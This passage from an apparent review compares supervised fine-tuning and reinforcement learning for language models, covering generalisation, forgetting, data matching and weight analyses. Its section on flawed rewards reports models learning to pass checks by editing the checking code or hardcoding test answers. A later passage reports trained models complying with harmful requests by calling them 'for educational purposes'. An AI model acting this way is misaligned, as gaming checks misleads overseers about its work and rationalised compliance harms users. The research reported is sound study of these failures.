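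*Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that RL consistently outperformed SFT in legal translation. It also cites a study of medical multiple-choice questions in which RL's out-of-distribution accuracy was 8 points higher than SFT's.

For agents that operate a computer through a terminal, *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a base model gave the worst results of the training recipes it compared, and that SFT on varied data before RL improved the final results. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that RL hardly converged without SFT, because the base model followed the task instructions poorly. These results agree with Chu and colleagues' failed runs, but they don't test whether RL generalises better than further SFT from the same checkpoint.

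### Refusals and flawed rewards

Evidence that RL generalises better comes mostly from games and mathematics. Direct comparisons on safety behaviour are rare, and the clearest one concerns refusals. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained reasoning models on prompts from STAR-1, a safety dataset of about 1,000 examples. SFT trained the models to imitate reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, while RL used scores from a reward model, a separate network that rates responses. The paper compares the trained models on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

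| Model | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

RL led by 0.07 on both models. The choice of SFT data made a larger difference, as the first model scored 0.25 and 0.41 with two other safety datasets. A higher refusal rate is ambiguous, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Jia and colleagues show that their RL models still solve mathematics and science problems, but their main comparison does not test whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. RL may therefore have improved the models' judgement or just made them more cautious.

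Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks in their tests of forgetting but averaged their scores with those of the other tasks, so the main results do not show how much either method damaged safety behaviour.

Other experiments concern reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one program file and the code that checks the answer in another. The models could pass the check by solving the puzzle or by altering either file.

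The SFT dataset consists of the 15,599 solutions that passed the check, out of about 16,000 collected from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of the solutions that passed involved cheating. The lower bound therefore concerns the probability of passing the check, whether honestly or by cheating.

After SFT on the contaminated data, the models almost never cheated. RL then raised the rate sharply in several models, to over 96% in the final test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Of eight models that received RL without this SFT, only two learned to cheat. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even with the SFT. In separate runs with 2,000 SFT examples, cheating began earlier in RL when a higher proportion of the examples contained cheating.

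Here SFT introduced occasional cheating, and RL made it common. The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where a model can pass the visible tests by copying their expected answers into its code. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned reward hacking through RL also became more misaligned on separate evaluations. Better generalisation is therefore not always desirable, because models can generalise exploits as well as skills.

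*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* reports a different failure, in which RL with a verifier that the agents could exploit raised scores on the training distribution but lowered them on other tasks. Starting from more varied SFT data reversed this decline. Neither this experiment nor Khalifa and colleagues' compares equal amounts of SFT and RL on a flawed reward, so they do not show which method is more vulnerable.

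### What else differed besides the objective

The main comparisons changed several things at once:

| Comparison | Who wrote the SFT responses | Responses available to each method | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | An expert | SFT: one answer per prompt; RL: repeated attempts with feedback | Equal estimated compute |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | SFT: a fixed set of correct traces; RL: 16 samples each time a prompt appeared | About 1.5 passes over the problems for both |
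| Lu and colleagues, recognition tasks | The datasets' annotators | SFT: one label or location per image; RL: 8 samples per prompt | 600 steps for both |
| Chen and colleagues | A larger Llama model, or the starting model | SFT: correct responses only, up to 5 per prompt when self-generated; RL: 5 new samples each time | Two passes for both |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | SFT: a fixed set of traces; RL: new samples scored by a reward model | SFT: five passes; RL: 500 episodes |

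In every row, RL learned from poor responses as well as good ones, while the main SFT runs used only responses that someone had written or selected as good. RL also sampled from the model as training changed it, whereas even Chen and colleagues' self-generated SFT data came only from the starting checkpoint.

Training runs of equal length can use very different amounts of data. Huan and colleagues' RL run lasted 140 steps with a batch size of 512. If the batch size counts prompts, which fits their figure of 1.5 passes over the data, the model generated about 1.15 million responses. SFT used at most about 47,000 distinct solutions, if each problem had one. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times the RL rate. The two methods need not use the same learning rate, but such a high rate could contribute to forgetting, and the main comparison does not vary it.

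The studies also test different kinds of generalisation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) distinguishes keeping old abilities from acquiring new ones that transfer, and notes that many comparisons focus mainly on the first. Comparing final scores with starting scores helps to separate the two. On Huan and colleagues' non-reasoning tasks, RL finished 32 points above SFT on thinking traces, but about 25 of those points came from SFT falling below the base model. In Chu and colleagues' test in new cities, RL's improvement over its starting score accounted for 61 points of the 67-point gap. A method that prevented forgetting could therefore close most of the gap in the mathematics-trained models without reproducing RL's improvement in navigation.

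The type of demonstration also matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* points out that Chu and colleagues trained on demonstrations without long worked reasoning, and that Huan and colleagues trained for relatively few passes over the data. Training on an expert's final equation gives a model little practice in checking which card rule applies, whereas a worked solution could state the rule and use it.

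The amount of data may be the easiest difference to remove. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reports that a comparison using the same prompts can still give RL eight times as many responses, and that matching the total number of responses closes the gap. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also found that ordinary SFT with suitable data could match or exceed RL.

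## Supervised fine-tuning with data matched to reinforcement learning

If RL generalises better partly because it trains on more responses, SFT should catch up when trained on the same number. Hou, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve general ones, covering science, planning, common sense and other subjects. RL with GRPO sampled eight rollouts per problem, about 138,000 in all. This training raised the average mathematics score from 42.7% to 50.9% and the average general score from 33.8% to 43.8%.

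### Matching the number of responses

The SFT responses came from two sources, a larger model called Qwen3-14B (the teacher) and the RL-trained model itself. The simplest datasets had one correct response per problem. Hou and colleagues then built three more, each matched to what RL had used:

- about 10,000 responses, one correct response for each problem that RL had solved at least once;
- about 39,600 responses, with as many correct ones per problem as RL had found;
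- about 138,000 responses, made up of those 39,600 and about 98,600 wrong ones.

The 10,000-response dataset gave better general reasoning than the larger one that also included problems RL had never solved. Matching the number of correct responses brought SFT to just below RL, and adding the wrong ones closed the gap. These are the general averages, to compare with 43.8% for RL:

| Dataset | Teacher's responses | RL model's responses | Best mixture |
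|---|---|---|---|
| One correct response per problem | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 (70% from the RL model) |
| All rollouts matched | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 (90% from the RL model) |

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT on the best mixture generalises better than RL, but the evidence for this is weak. SFT's lead is 0.6 points, about one standard error, and the standard errors leave out variation between training runs because each method had only one run. Hou and colleagues also chose the best mixture by its score on the same benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and SFT again matched RL, scoring 42.6% against 42.5%.

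The experiment also trained a base model by SFT on responses from its own RL-trained version, a comparison that DeepSeek's developers did not run. Training on one correct response per problem raised its average in mathematics to 51.3%, slightly above RL's 50.9%. The SFT loss therefore did not prevent the model from acquiring the mathematical accuracy that RL had produced.

### Where the responses come from

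Going from one response per problem to the full matched set added 5.0 points when the responses came from the RL model, but only 1.8 when they came from the teacher. Training on the teacher's full set gained 2.9 points, compared with 10 from RL. The teacher's solutions were adequate for mathematics, though, where training on one per problem gave an average of 50.3%.

SFT thus matched RL only when most or all of its data came from a model already trained with RL, except on Qwen3-8B-Base, where half was enough. This shows that SFT can learn what RL has found, but not that it could find the same things without RL. Training on correct responses from the starting model would be a fairer test of SFT as a substitute, since those responses need no RL. Hou and colleagues did not test this, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments such data did not prevent forgetting.

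### Answer format as part of the gap

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. After SFT on one teacher response per problem, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on it and 0.8% on a related test, MMLU-Pro+. As with Huan and colleagues' HaluEval scores, the most likely explanation is that the scoring program found no usable answer in most responses, because they were in the wrong format or never finished. Hou and colleagues do not discuss these scores, so this is an inference.

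The untrained model scored only 9.2% on MMLU-Pro in their tests. In another evaluation, by Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, the same model scored 26.6%, so the testing procedure clearly matters. Leaving out the two MMLU-Pro tests changes the comparison considerably:

| Model | All 12 benchmarks | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 37.5 |
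| SFT, one teacher response per problem | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, one RL-model response per problem | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, one response per problem, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

On the other ten benchmarks, SFT on the mixture was already within about a quarter of a point of RL, even without matched rollouts. RL was better at preserving or teaching the useful ability to give an answer in a readable form, but a model can lose that ability and still reason well. The larger datasets may have closed the gap mainly by restoring it. Regrading the saved responses with a more tolerant program would show how much of the gap came from answer format.

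### Training on wrong responses

Wrong responses have no weight in the lower bound, so the bound gives no reason to expect that training on them helps. They make up 71% of the fully matched dataset, where each has the same weight as a correct one, so a model that reproduced this dataset perfectly would solve about 29% of its training problems.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong responses help because most of their steps are sound. Two language models graded 10,000 wrong responses from each source and judged the intermediate work correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. In a further run, replacing about 10,000 of the wrong responses with new correct ones changed the general average from 43.7% to 43.4%, which is within the margin of error. So the wrong responses were about as useful as extra correct ones. But nearly 90,000 of them stayed in the dataset, and replacing them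 all would be a stronger test.

Tian and colleagues found a much larger effect. They collected mathematical reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B and trained models on either traces with correct final answers or the same number with wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.5% in mathematics after either kind of training, but on MMLU-Pro it scored 53.7% after training on wrong traces and 32.7% after training on correct ones. They attribute the MMLU-Pro gap to variety, arguing that correct traces resemble one another, so a model fits them quickly and picks up shortcuts, whereas wrong traces fail in many ways and are slower to learn.

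Answer format may also play a part here. Qwen2.5-14B trained on the wrong traces led by 20.5 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 0.6 on HeadQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about healthcare. A large improvement in general reasoning should have produced a clearer gain on both.

It is also uncertain how many of the traces marked wrong were actually wrong. When Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematical traces under "Evaluation System". If this means that the grader marked sound solutions as wrong, most of these traces were correct, which would explain why training on them worked equally well for mathematics. The same doubt applies to Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that wrong traces did little harm.

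### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues propose that eight responses per problem teach more than one because larger datasets contain more of the unusual ways to solve a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each response, which produced a list of 138, from substitution to generating functions. They count a method as covered if it appears at least 100 times in a dataset. The RL model's data covered 101 methods with one response per problem and 132 with eight.

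Some of this increase comes from dataset size alone, because the threshold is a fixed count. A method used in 0.5% of responses in both datasets appears about 70 times in the smaller one and about 690 times in the larger one.

Hou and colleagues also removed the responses that used rare methods and trained a model on the rest. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct responses. A model trained with the rare-method responses included used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct responses. Including the rare-method responses increased the model's use of these methods by only about a fifth, but raised the share of uses that were in correct responses from 9% to 20%. Most of the extra correct responses therefore came from higher accuracy when using these methods, and on this benchmark higher accuracy may just mean more readable answers.

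Hou and colleagues' theorem about a very small transformer supports the same explanation. Each training prompt contains a cue for each of its K correct answers, mixed with irrelevant words, and the model must learn which words to attend to. In the SFT data, one answer to each question is common and the others are rare. The out-of-distribution prompts contain the cue for only one answer.

RL learns to attend to every cue equally, and its error on the new prompts is at most of order 1/K³. SFT does as well if the required answer made up at least 1/log K of the training answers to that question. If the answer's share was 1/K or less, SFT gives it a probability of at most one half, because the model never learned to prefer the cue for that answer to the irrelevant words.

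The theorem concerns an answer's share of the data, and collecting more responses from the same source does not raise that share on average. The threshold is also high. With K = 100, an answer needs a share of about 22%, so at most four answers to any question can qualify. In the theorem, RL learns these answers equally because the model starts with equal probabilities for them and follows the exact gradient. Real models start with unequal probabilities, and sampling can make RL widen the differences, as Lochab and colleagues found. The theorem shows that coverage can matter, but not that coverage closed the gap in the experiments.

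### Varying the instructions

In Chu and colleagues' card game, every SFT prompt stated the same rule, so the model could have learned to ignore it. Lin, Sang and colleagues tested this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

They tested the models by stating a new rule in the prompt but scoring the response by the old one. After SFT on Sokoban, Qwen solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none when the prompt replaced "up" and "down" with numbers or letters. When the prompt specified numbers but responses were scored by the old words, it scored 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but was answering in the old vocabulary. Llama behaved the same way in both games, but Qwen scored only 1% by the old rule in the card game, so this explanation does not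 cover every failure.

The remedy was to vary the instructions during training, for example by giving the four moves new random names in each example. Success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92% for Qwen. In the card game, varied rules helped with face-card values of 5 or 7 but hardly at all with the values 11, 12 and 13 that Chu and colleagues had used. That required worked reasoning in the training responses:

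| Qwen2.5-7B, success rate in % | Card game, values 11–13 | Card game, five cards | Sokoban, random symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 6 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, varied instructions | 7 | 1 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 86 | 26 | 22 | 28 |
| SFT, both | 89 | 29 | 100 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 80 | 22 | 55 | 10 |

SFT with both changes beat RL on all four of these tests. With Llama, RL still scored higher on the five-card game, at 37% against 23%. Lin and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on the test tasks, so every method's scores are somewhat too high. The worked reasoning came from a copy of Qwen3-8B that they had first trained with RL on each game, so this part of the successful SFT data was a product of RL, as in Hou and colleagues' experiment. The varied instructions did not come from RL, and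 they alone fixed the renamed moves.

### Filtering out the hardest examples

Lu and colleagues improved the SFT data in their vision experiments without training another model by RL. They sampled eight responses from the starting model for each training image. They called an example easy if all eight were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. GRPO learns almost nothing from easy or hard examples, while SFT learns from all three groups.

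Training only on hard examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it on artistic renditions by 14.1. Training on medium examples raised accuracy on both, by 7.3 and 1.4 points respectively. Hard examples made up 13.5% of the photograph dataset but produced the largest gradients, and even a dataset with 5% hard examples lowered accuracy on artistic renditions by 3.7 points compared with one that had none.

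With the hard examples removed, SFT averaged 61.1% on the four out-of-distribution tests, compared with 59.5% for RL and 57.6% for ordinary SFT. (Lu and colleagues report 62.1%, but their four scores average 61.1%.) They attribute RL's advantage over ordinary SFT to its focus on medium examples. But SFT did better with easy and medium examples together than with medium ones alone, so avoiding hard examples seems to matter more than concentrating on medium ones. Hou and colleagues' result with unsolved problems also suggests this.

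SFT on filtered data did not always outperform RL. When Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters of the 3-billion-parameter model, SFT on medium examples scored 45.0% on artistic renditions, compared with 35.0% for ordinary SFT and 50.6% for RL.

### Training for longer

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, the base model Huan and colleagues used, on mathematical reasoning traces from the same teacher, but for eight passes over the data instead of about 1.5. Scores on several other kinds of task fell early in training, then recovered and ended above the starting level. Responses became much longer during the dip and shortened as scores recovered.

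In this table, all three trained models received 640 updates, but the last one used batches eight times as large:

| Benchmark | Before training | 20,000 examples, 1 pass | 2,500 examples, 8 passes | 20,000 examples, 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 46.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 68.9 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 72.8 |

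Even the single-pass model gained 20 points on HaluEval, where Huan and colleagues' SFT models scored 2% to 3%. SFT on mathematics therefore does not always cause the collapse they reported.

Training repeatedly on 2,500 examples beat a single pass over 20,000 on three of the four tests, consistent with Kopiczko and colleagues' findings. Hou and colleagues, however, found that with the amount of training held fixed, SFT on fewer distinct responses for more passes gave worse general reasoning. The length and origin of the responses may explain the difference. Long traces from another model are hard to imitate, and Kopiczko and colleagues' single-pass models often failed to finish their responses. A model can probably learn to imitate its own RL-trained version in one pass, after which new responses help more than repeats.

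More training does not make up for poor data or a weak model. Ren and colleagues also trained on human-written solutions of mixed quality from NuminaMath, a common source in studies of SFT. After eight passes, the score on LiveCodeBench had fallen from 37.5% to 20.4%. With the good traces, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved only marginally or got worse on every benchmark. Training for 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate broadly lowered even the 14-billion-parameter model's scores.

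Models trained on the full traces also complied with harmful requests much more often than models trained on the same solutions without the reasoning. They often justified complying, for instance by reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67% of responses after training on full traces, 31% after training on the solutions alone and 6% before training.

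Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on the same problems and for the same number of updates as SFT, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks. They do not claim that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and GRPO is sensitive to the reward design. SFT also benefited from a larger teacher.

### The cost of matched data

A defender of the original finding can accept most of these results. Both Chu and colleagues and Huan and colleagues compared RL with SFT on data that a developer might have, and RL did better. Hou and colleagues had to run RL first, then sample again from the trained model, to match it. Their one-response datasets alone allowed up to 128 attempts per problem, or as many as 2.2 million in total, compared with 138,000 rollouts in the RL run. They also had to search for the right mixture, which differed between the two models.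 RL produces suitable responses as it trains and adjusts them as the model improves.

This reply is a strong objection to the claim that SFT can replace RL, but it implies that the SFT loss was not what limited the earlier models. It is a weaker objection to simpler or faster remedies. Varying the instructions takes a few lines of code, and Lu and colleagues' filtered SFT was 3.2 to 4.9 times as fast as GRPO, including the time to sample and sort the examples. These advantages depend on already having good responses to imitate. A developer with a verifier but no such responses still has to generate them, through RL or through repeated sampling and filtering.

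## Explanations of the difference in generalisation

SFT on well-chosen data can match RL, so the loss alone does not explain why RL usually generalises better. Researchers have looked for the cause in how far training moves the model, how easily answers can be checked, how the model's weights change, and how the data is sampled. SFT on the model's own correct answers is a useful test case for all of these explanations, because it keeps the SFT loss but changes where the data comes from.

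### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that RL forgets less because it changes the model less. Many policies solve a new task equally well. RL tends to find one close to the starting model, while SFT pulls the model towards whatever policy wrote the demonstrations. They measure the change as

E_x[KL(π₀‖π)]

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning, π is the model afterwards, and the average is over prompts from the new task. Computing this requires no data from the old tasks.

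RL's Razor fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. It trained dozens of models with different settings for both SFT and RL, then compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so they stayed close to the original model as a by-product of training. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics demonstrations for SFT and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, so the two methods also differed in which model produced the training answers.

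In a more controlled experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits to name any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so every image had five correct labels. They measured forgetting on a clothing-recognition task from pretraining. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL runs, while measures of change in the weights or activations explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. The divergence in the opposite order, KL(π‖π₀), explained 93% in the digit task, so this evidence barely distinguishes the two orders.

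This correlation could arise simply because longer training increases both quantities. An intervention by Shenfeld and colleagues provides better evidence. For each image, they calculated the fully accurate label distribution closest to the starting network's own, and ran SFT on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than RL did. The ordinary SFT labels were an extreme comparison, though. One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, although pretraining had taught the network to use all five even and all five odd labels.

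### The closest accurate policy

The fully accurate policy closest to the starting model is its own success-conditioned distribution, as Dymetman's result on the KL penalty implied. To derive this and the distance, take the starting model as π_ref, let c be its pass rate on a prompt, and let q be any distribution over correct responses. A correct response has probability π_ref = c × π_ref⁺, so

KL(q‖π_ref) = E_q[log(q/(c × π_ref⁺))]

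= log(1/c) + KL(q‖π_ref⁺)

The last term is zero only when q = π_ref⁺, and the distance is then log(1/c), which is 2.3 nats for a pass rate c of 0.1. If a teacher's correct solutions are 1,000 tokens long and differ from the model's own by 0.1 nats per token, imitating the teacher perfectly moves the model 102.3 nats from where it started.

SFT on unlimited filtered samples from the starting model aims at this same policy. So the logarithm in the SFT objective does not move the model towards a distant solution, but training on another author's answers can. The oracle labels in the digit experiment count as filtered samples because they have the same distribution as labels sampled from the starting network with the wrong ones removed.

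Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradients converge to the closest accurate policy, but only if each update fits its target almost exactly and the set of possible policies has a geometry that neural networks generally lack. Ordinary gradient steps don't necessarily preserve the relative probabilities of the model's correct answers. In the four-answer example, RL widens B's lead over A, whereas the closest accurate policy keeps their original ratio. This may partly explain why oracle SFT did better than RL.

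The theorem also concerns KL(π‖π₀), while the measure of forgetting uses KL(π₀‖π), which grows without limit as a model eliminates its remaining errors. If the starting pass rate is 0.5 and training keeps the proportions of correct answers the same, KL(π₀‖π) is 1.6 nats at 99% accuracy and 3.9 nats at 99.99%. It would be surprising if the last 0.99 points of accuracy caused that much more forgetting.

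### Tests with self-generated answers

If distance explains forgetting, SFT on the model's own correct answers should cause about as little forgetting as RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of this on the chemistry questions. Their "1–0 Reinforce" method samples responses from the current model and trains only on the correct ones, which amounts to SFT on data that is regenerated as the model changes. It retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of good and bad responses by other models, forgot about as much as SFT. Lai and colleagues had credited RL's advantage to learning from wrong answers, but in this experiment learning from wrong answers was neither necessary nor sufficient for retaining old abilities.

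With Llama-3.2-1B, Chen and colleagues found that SFT on a fixed set of the starting model's own correct answers caused even more forgetting than SFT on a larger model's answers, while RL caused almost none. This does not necessarily contradict the derivation, which assumes unlimited samples, because they had at most five per prompt. A model that memorises a single response y ends up with a KL divergence of −log π_ref(y) from the starting model. For a 500-token answer with an average of 0.3 nats per token, that is 150 nats, even though the starting model wrote the answer itself. Fresh sampling discourages this memorisation because every new batch contains different wordings.

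Finite data can therefore reconcile the two results only if Chen and colleagues' self-trained model moved at least as far as the one trained on the larger model's answers. A direct test would keep the number of responses and updates fixed, vary how often the model generates new data, and measure both KL divergence and forgetting.

Staying close to the starting model can preserve an ability, but it does not explain new gains, such as RL's large improvement on navigation routes in new cities in Chu and colleagues' experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they cannot explain why a large change on the new task damages performance on old ones.

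### Checking answers and writing them

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from a puzzle about learning from human preferences. The data are pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. A developer can train the policy directly on these pairs, for example with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), or train a reward model on them and use it to score the policy's own samples during RL. The second method often works better, even though the reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond what is in the pairs.

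Under ideal conditions the two routes give the same policy. Suppose the reward model can represent only rewards of the form r(y) = log π(y), where π is some policy in the set under consideration. RL with an entropy bonus, which encourages varied responses, then looks for the policy q that maximises

E_q[log π(y)] − E_q[log q(y)] = −KL(q‖π)

The maximum is at q = π. RL only recovers the policy already contained in the reward, so choosing the best-fitting reward is the same as choosing the best-fitting policy. The proof requires exact optimisation and a one-to-one match between rewards and policies.

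Swamy and colleagues nevertheless found a gap in practice when they trained Pythia models to summarise posts. They used DPO for both offline and online training. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers applied DPO to the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries more often than those from offline DPO, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across dataset sizes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the online results, so a greater quantity of sampled data doesn't seem to explain the gap.

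Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training finds a simple reward model from limited data, and RL then needs to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, a much smaller set than all policies. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

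To test the explanation, Swamy and colleagues removed the gap in difficulty between writing and judging in two ways. First, they used two-word summaries, which are hardly more complex to write than to judge, and the online method gained at most about one percentage point. Second, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a human-written reference summary. A judge then needs to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The online method gave no improvement, but more offline training improved the score slightly, so the model had not already reached the maximum.

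Both results match the prediction, but each has another possible cause. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that has never seen the reference summary for a prompt may predict the score badly, and RL on a bad reward would fail even if judging were easier than writing.

The argument applies less directly to RL with an exact verifier. In mathematics, the verifier gives a new verdict on every response, so sampling produces information that a set of demonstrations lacks. SFT on self-generated answers should therefore gain from filtering, which adds those verdicts to the data. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues' models learned more from their own filtered solutions than from human-written ones. Swamy and colleagues' online method comes close to testing the prediction, since it changes the data and keeps the optimiser. However, it trains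 on ranked pairs instead of using SFT on the best responses alone, and their experiments cover only summarisation. The hypothesis also makes no clear prediction about forgetting.

### Rotations in the weights

Another group of researchers looked for the cause in the weights. Any weight matrix W has a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the singular values in Σ are the factors by which the matrix stretches them, and the columns of U are the corresponding output directions.

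Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B during training on Chu and colleagues' card game in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*. Llama's accuracy under the new card values peaked at 17.5% early in SFT and fell to 9.0% by the end, and RL then brought it back to 15.4%. Qwen's fell from 19.7% to 17.1% and recovered fully. Loss on held-out hands under the training rule kept falling throughout, so a developer watching only that loss would have missed the drop in accuracy.

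A later and fuller study, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, started RL from many SFT checkpoints. RL helped only when it started from intermediate checkpoints, where Llama already solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Outside this range, almost all sampled answers were wrong or almost all were right, which left RL little to learn from. RL rarely exceeded the best accuracy reached earlier in SFT, and the study concludes that RL mainly restores what SFT has lost.

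That conclusion is less certain outside the card game. After SFT on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.1% on six general benchmarks, and RL raised this to 54.6%, just below the 55.3% of the best earlier checkpoint. That checkpoint appears to be the untuned model, because its scores on all six mathematics benchmarks match those of the untuned model in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which has the same corresponding author. That paper seems to evaluate the same three models with four samples per question instead of one. It reports averages of 54.1% before training, 52.7% after SFT and 55.2% after RL, which puts RL above the starting point on this measure.

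Fine-tuning barely changed the singular values but rotated the singular vectors. Jin and colleagues replaced the singular vectors of the RL-trained model with those of the SFT model, and OOD accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6% for Llama and from 19.8% to 19.0% for Qwen. They take the result for Llama as proof that RL's gains depend on the directions it finds. But because the two models have nearly the same singular values, swapping in the SFT model's singular vectors nearly restores the SFT model, so accuracy would fall whatever had caused the forgetting.

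Stable singular values are not very informative either, because almost any small update would mostly rotate the singular vectors. To first order, the singular values of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix depend on only 4,096 of the 16.8 million components of a weight change. In the matrix that Jin and colleagues plot, SFT and RL also rotated the vectors by practically the same angles, so the amount of rotation does not distinguish the methods there.

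*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* provides a better test, because it discourages rotation during training. It adds a penalty to the SFT loss for each weight matrix,

λ‖U_kᵀ(W − W₀)V_k‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix and U_k and V_k contain its 768 leading singular vectors on each side. The penalty resists changes to how the matrix acts between these leading directions and leaves the rest free. These are the averages on the general benchmarks after SFT on mathematics:

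| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT with the rotation penalty | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 |

The rotation penalty recovered about half of the loss on the larger Qwen model and a quarter on the smaller one. SFT had not harmed Llama, so there was no loss to recover. DFT preserved slightly more on both Qwen models but left their mathematics scores below those of the untuned models, while the rotation penalty improved on ordinary SFT in mathematics too. Rotation of the leading directions may therefore contribute to forgetting, but limiting it recovered only part of the loss. If rotation is the cause, SFT on self-generated answers should cause less forgetting only where it rotates these directions less, and neither rotation study tested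 that.

### Features that SFT and RL change

Shi and colleagues examined activations instead of weights. They used sparse crosscoders, small networks that describe several models' activations with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If a feature matters much more for reconstructing one model's activations than another's, it is specific to that model.

SFT created many features found almost only in the tuned model, and most of the leading ones appeared early and stayed. RL created far fewer such features, and its leading features kept changing until late in training. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar contrast with a different method, which compared the tuned and original models' internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs. The similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, at comparable accuracy on the new task.

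Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method, since both models learned from the same problems. But as in Huan and colleagues' experiment, the SFT responses came from Qwen3-32B and the SFT learning rate was 50 times the RL rate. The new features may represent the teacher's style, or may just result from larger updates. Shi and colleagues did not run SFT on the model's own correct answers at a matched learning rate, which would separate these causes.

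They also looked for features that produce RL's gains on general tasks. They selected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model did not, then kept the features that were more active in the RL model across all five benchmarks. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Switching these features off made the RL models fail between 14% and 46% of the selected questions. Forcing them to a high value made the base models answer between 12.5% and 56% of the same questions correctly. The effects also appeared on two benchmarks not used in the selection.

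The selection of questions exaggerates these effects. The RL model starts with every selected question right and the base model with every one wrong, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. On most of the benchmarks, which offer four options, random guessing would correct about a quarter of the base model's errors. PIQA, one of the two additional benchmarks, has only two options, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it. Shi and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the selected features.

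Another proposed difference, the earlier finding that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights, seems to be an artefact. Shenfeld and colleagues traced it to a 16-bit number format that rounds very small updates to zero. With 32-bit numbers, the model performed the same but the updates were no longer sparse.

### Sampling without reward

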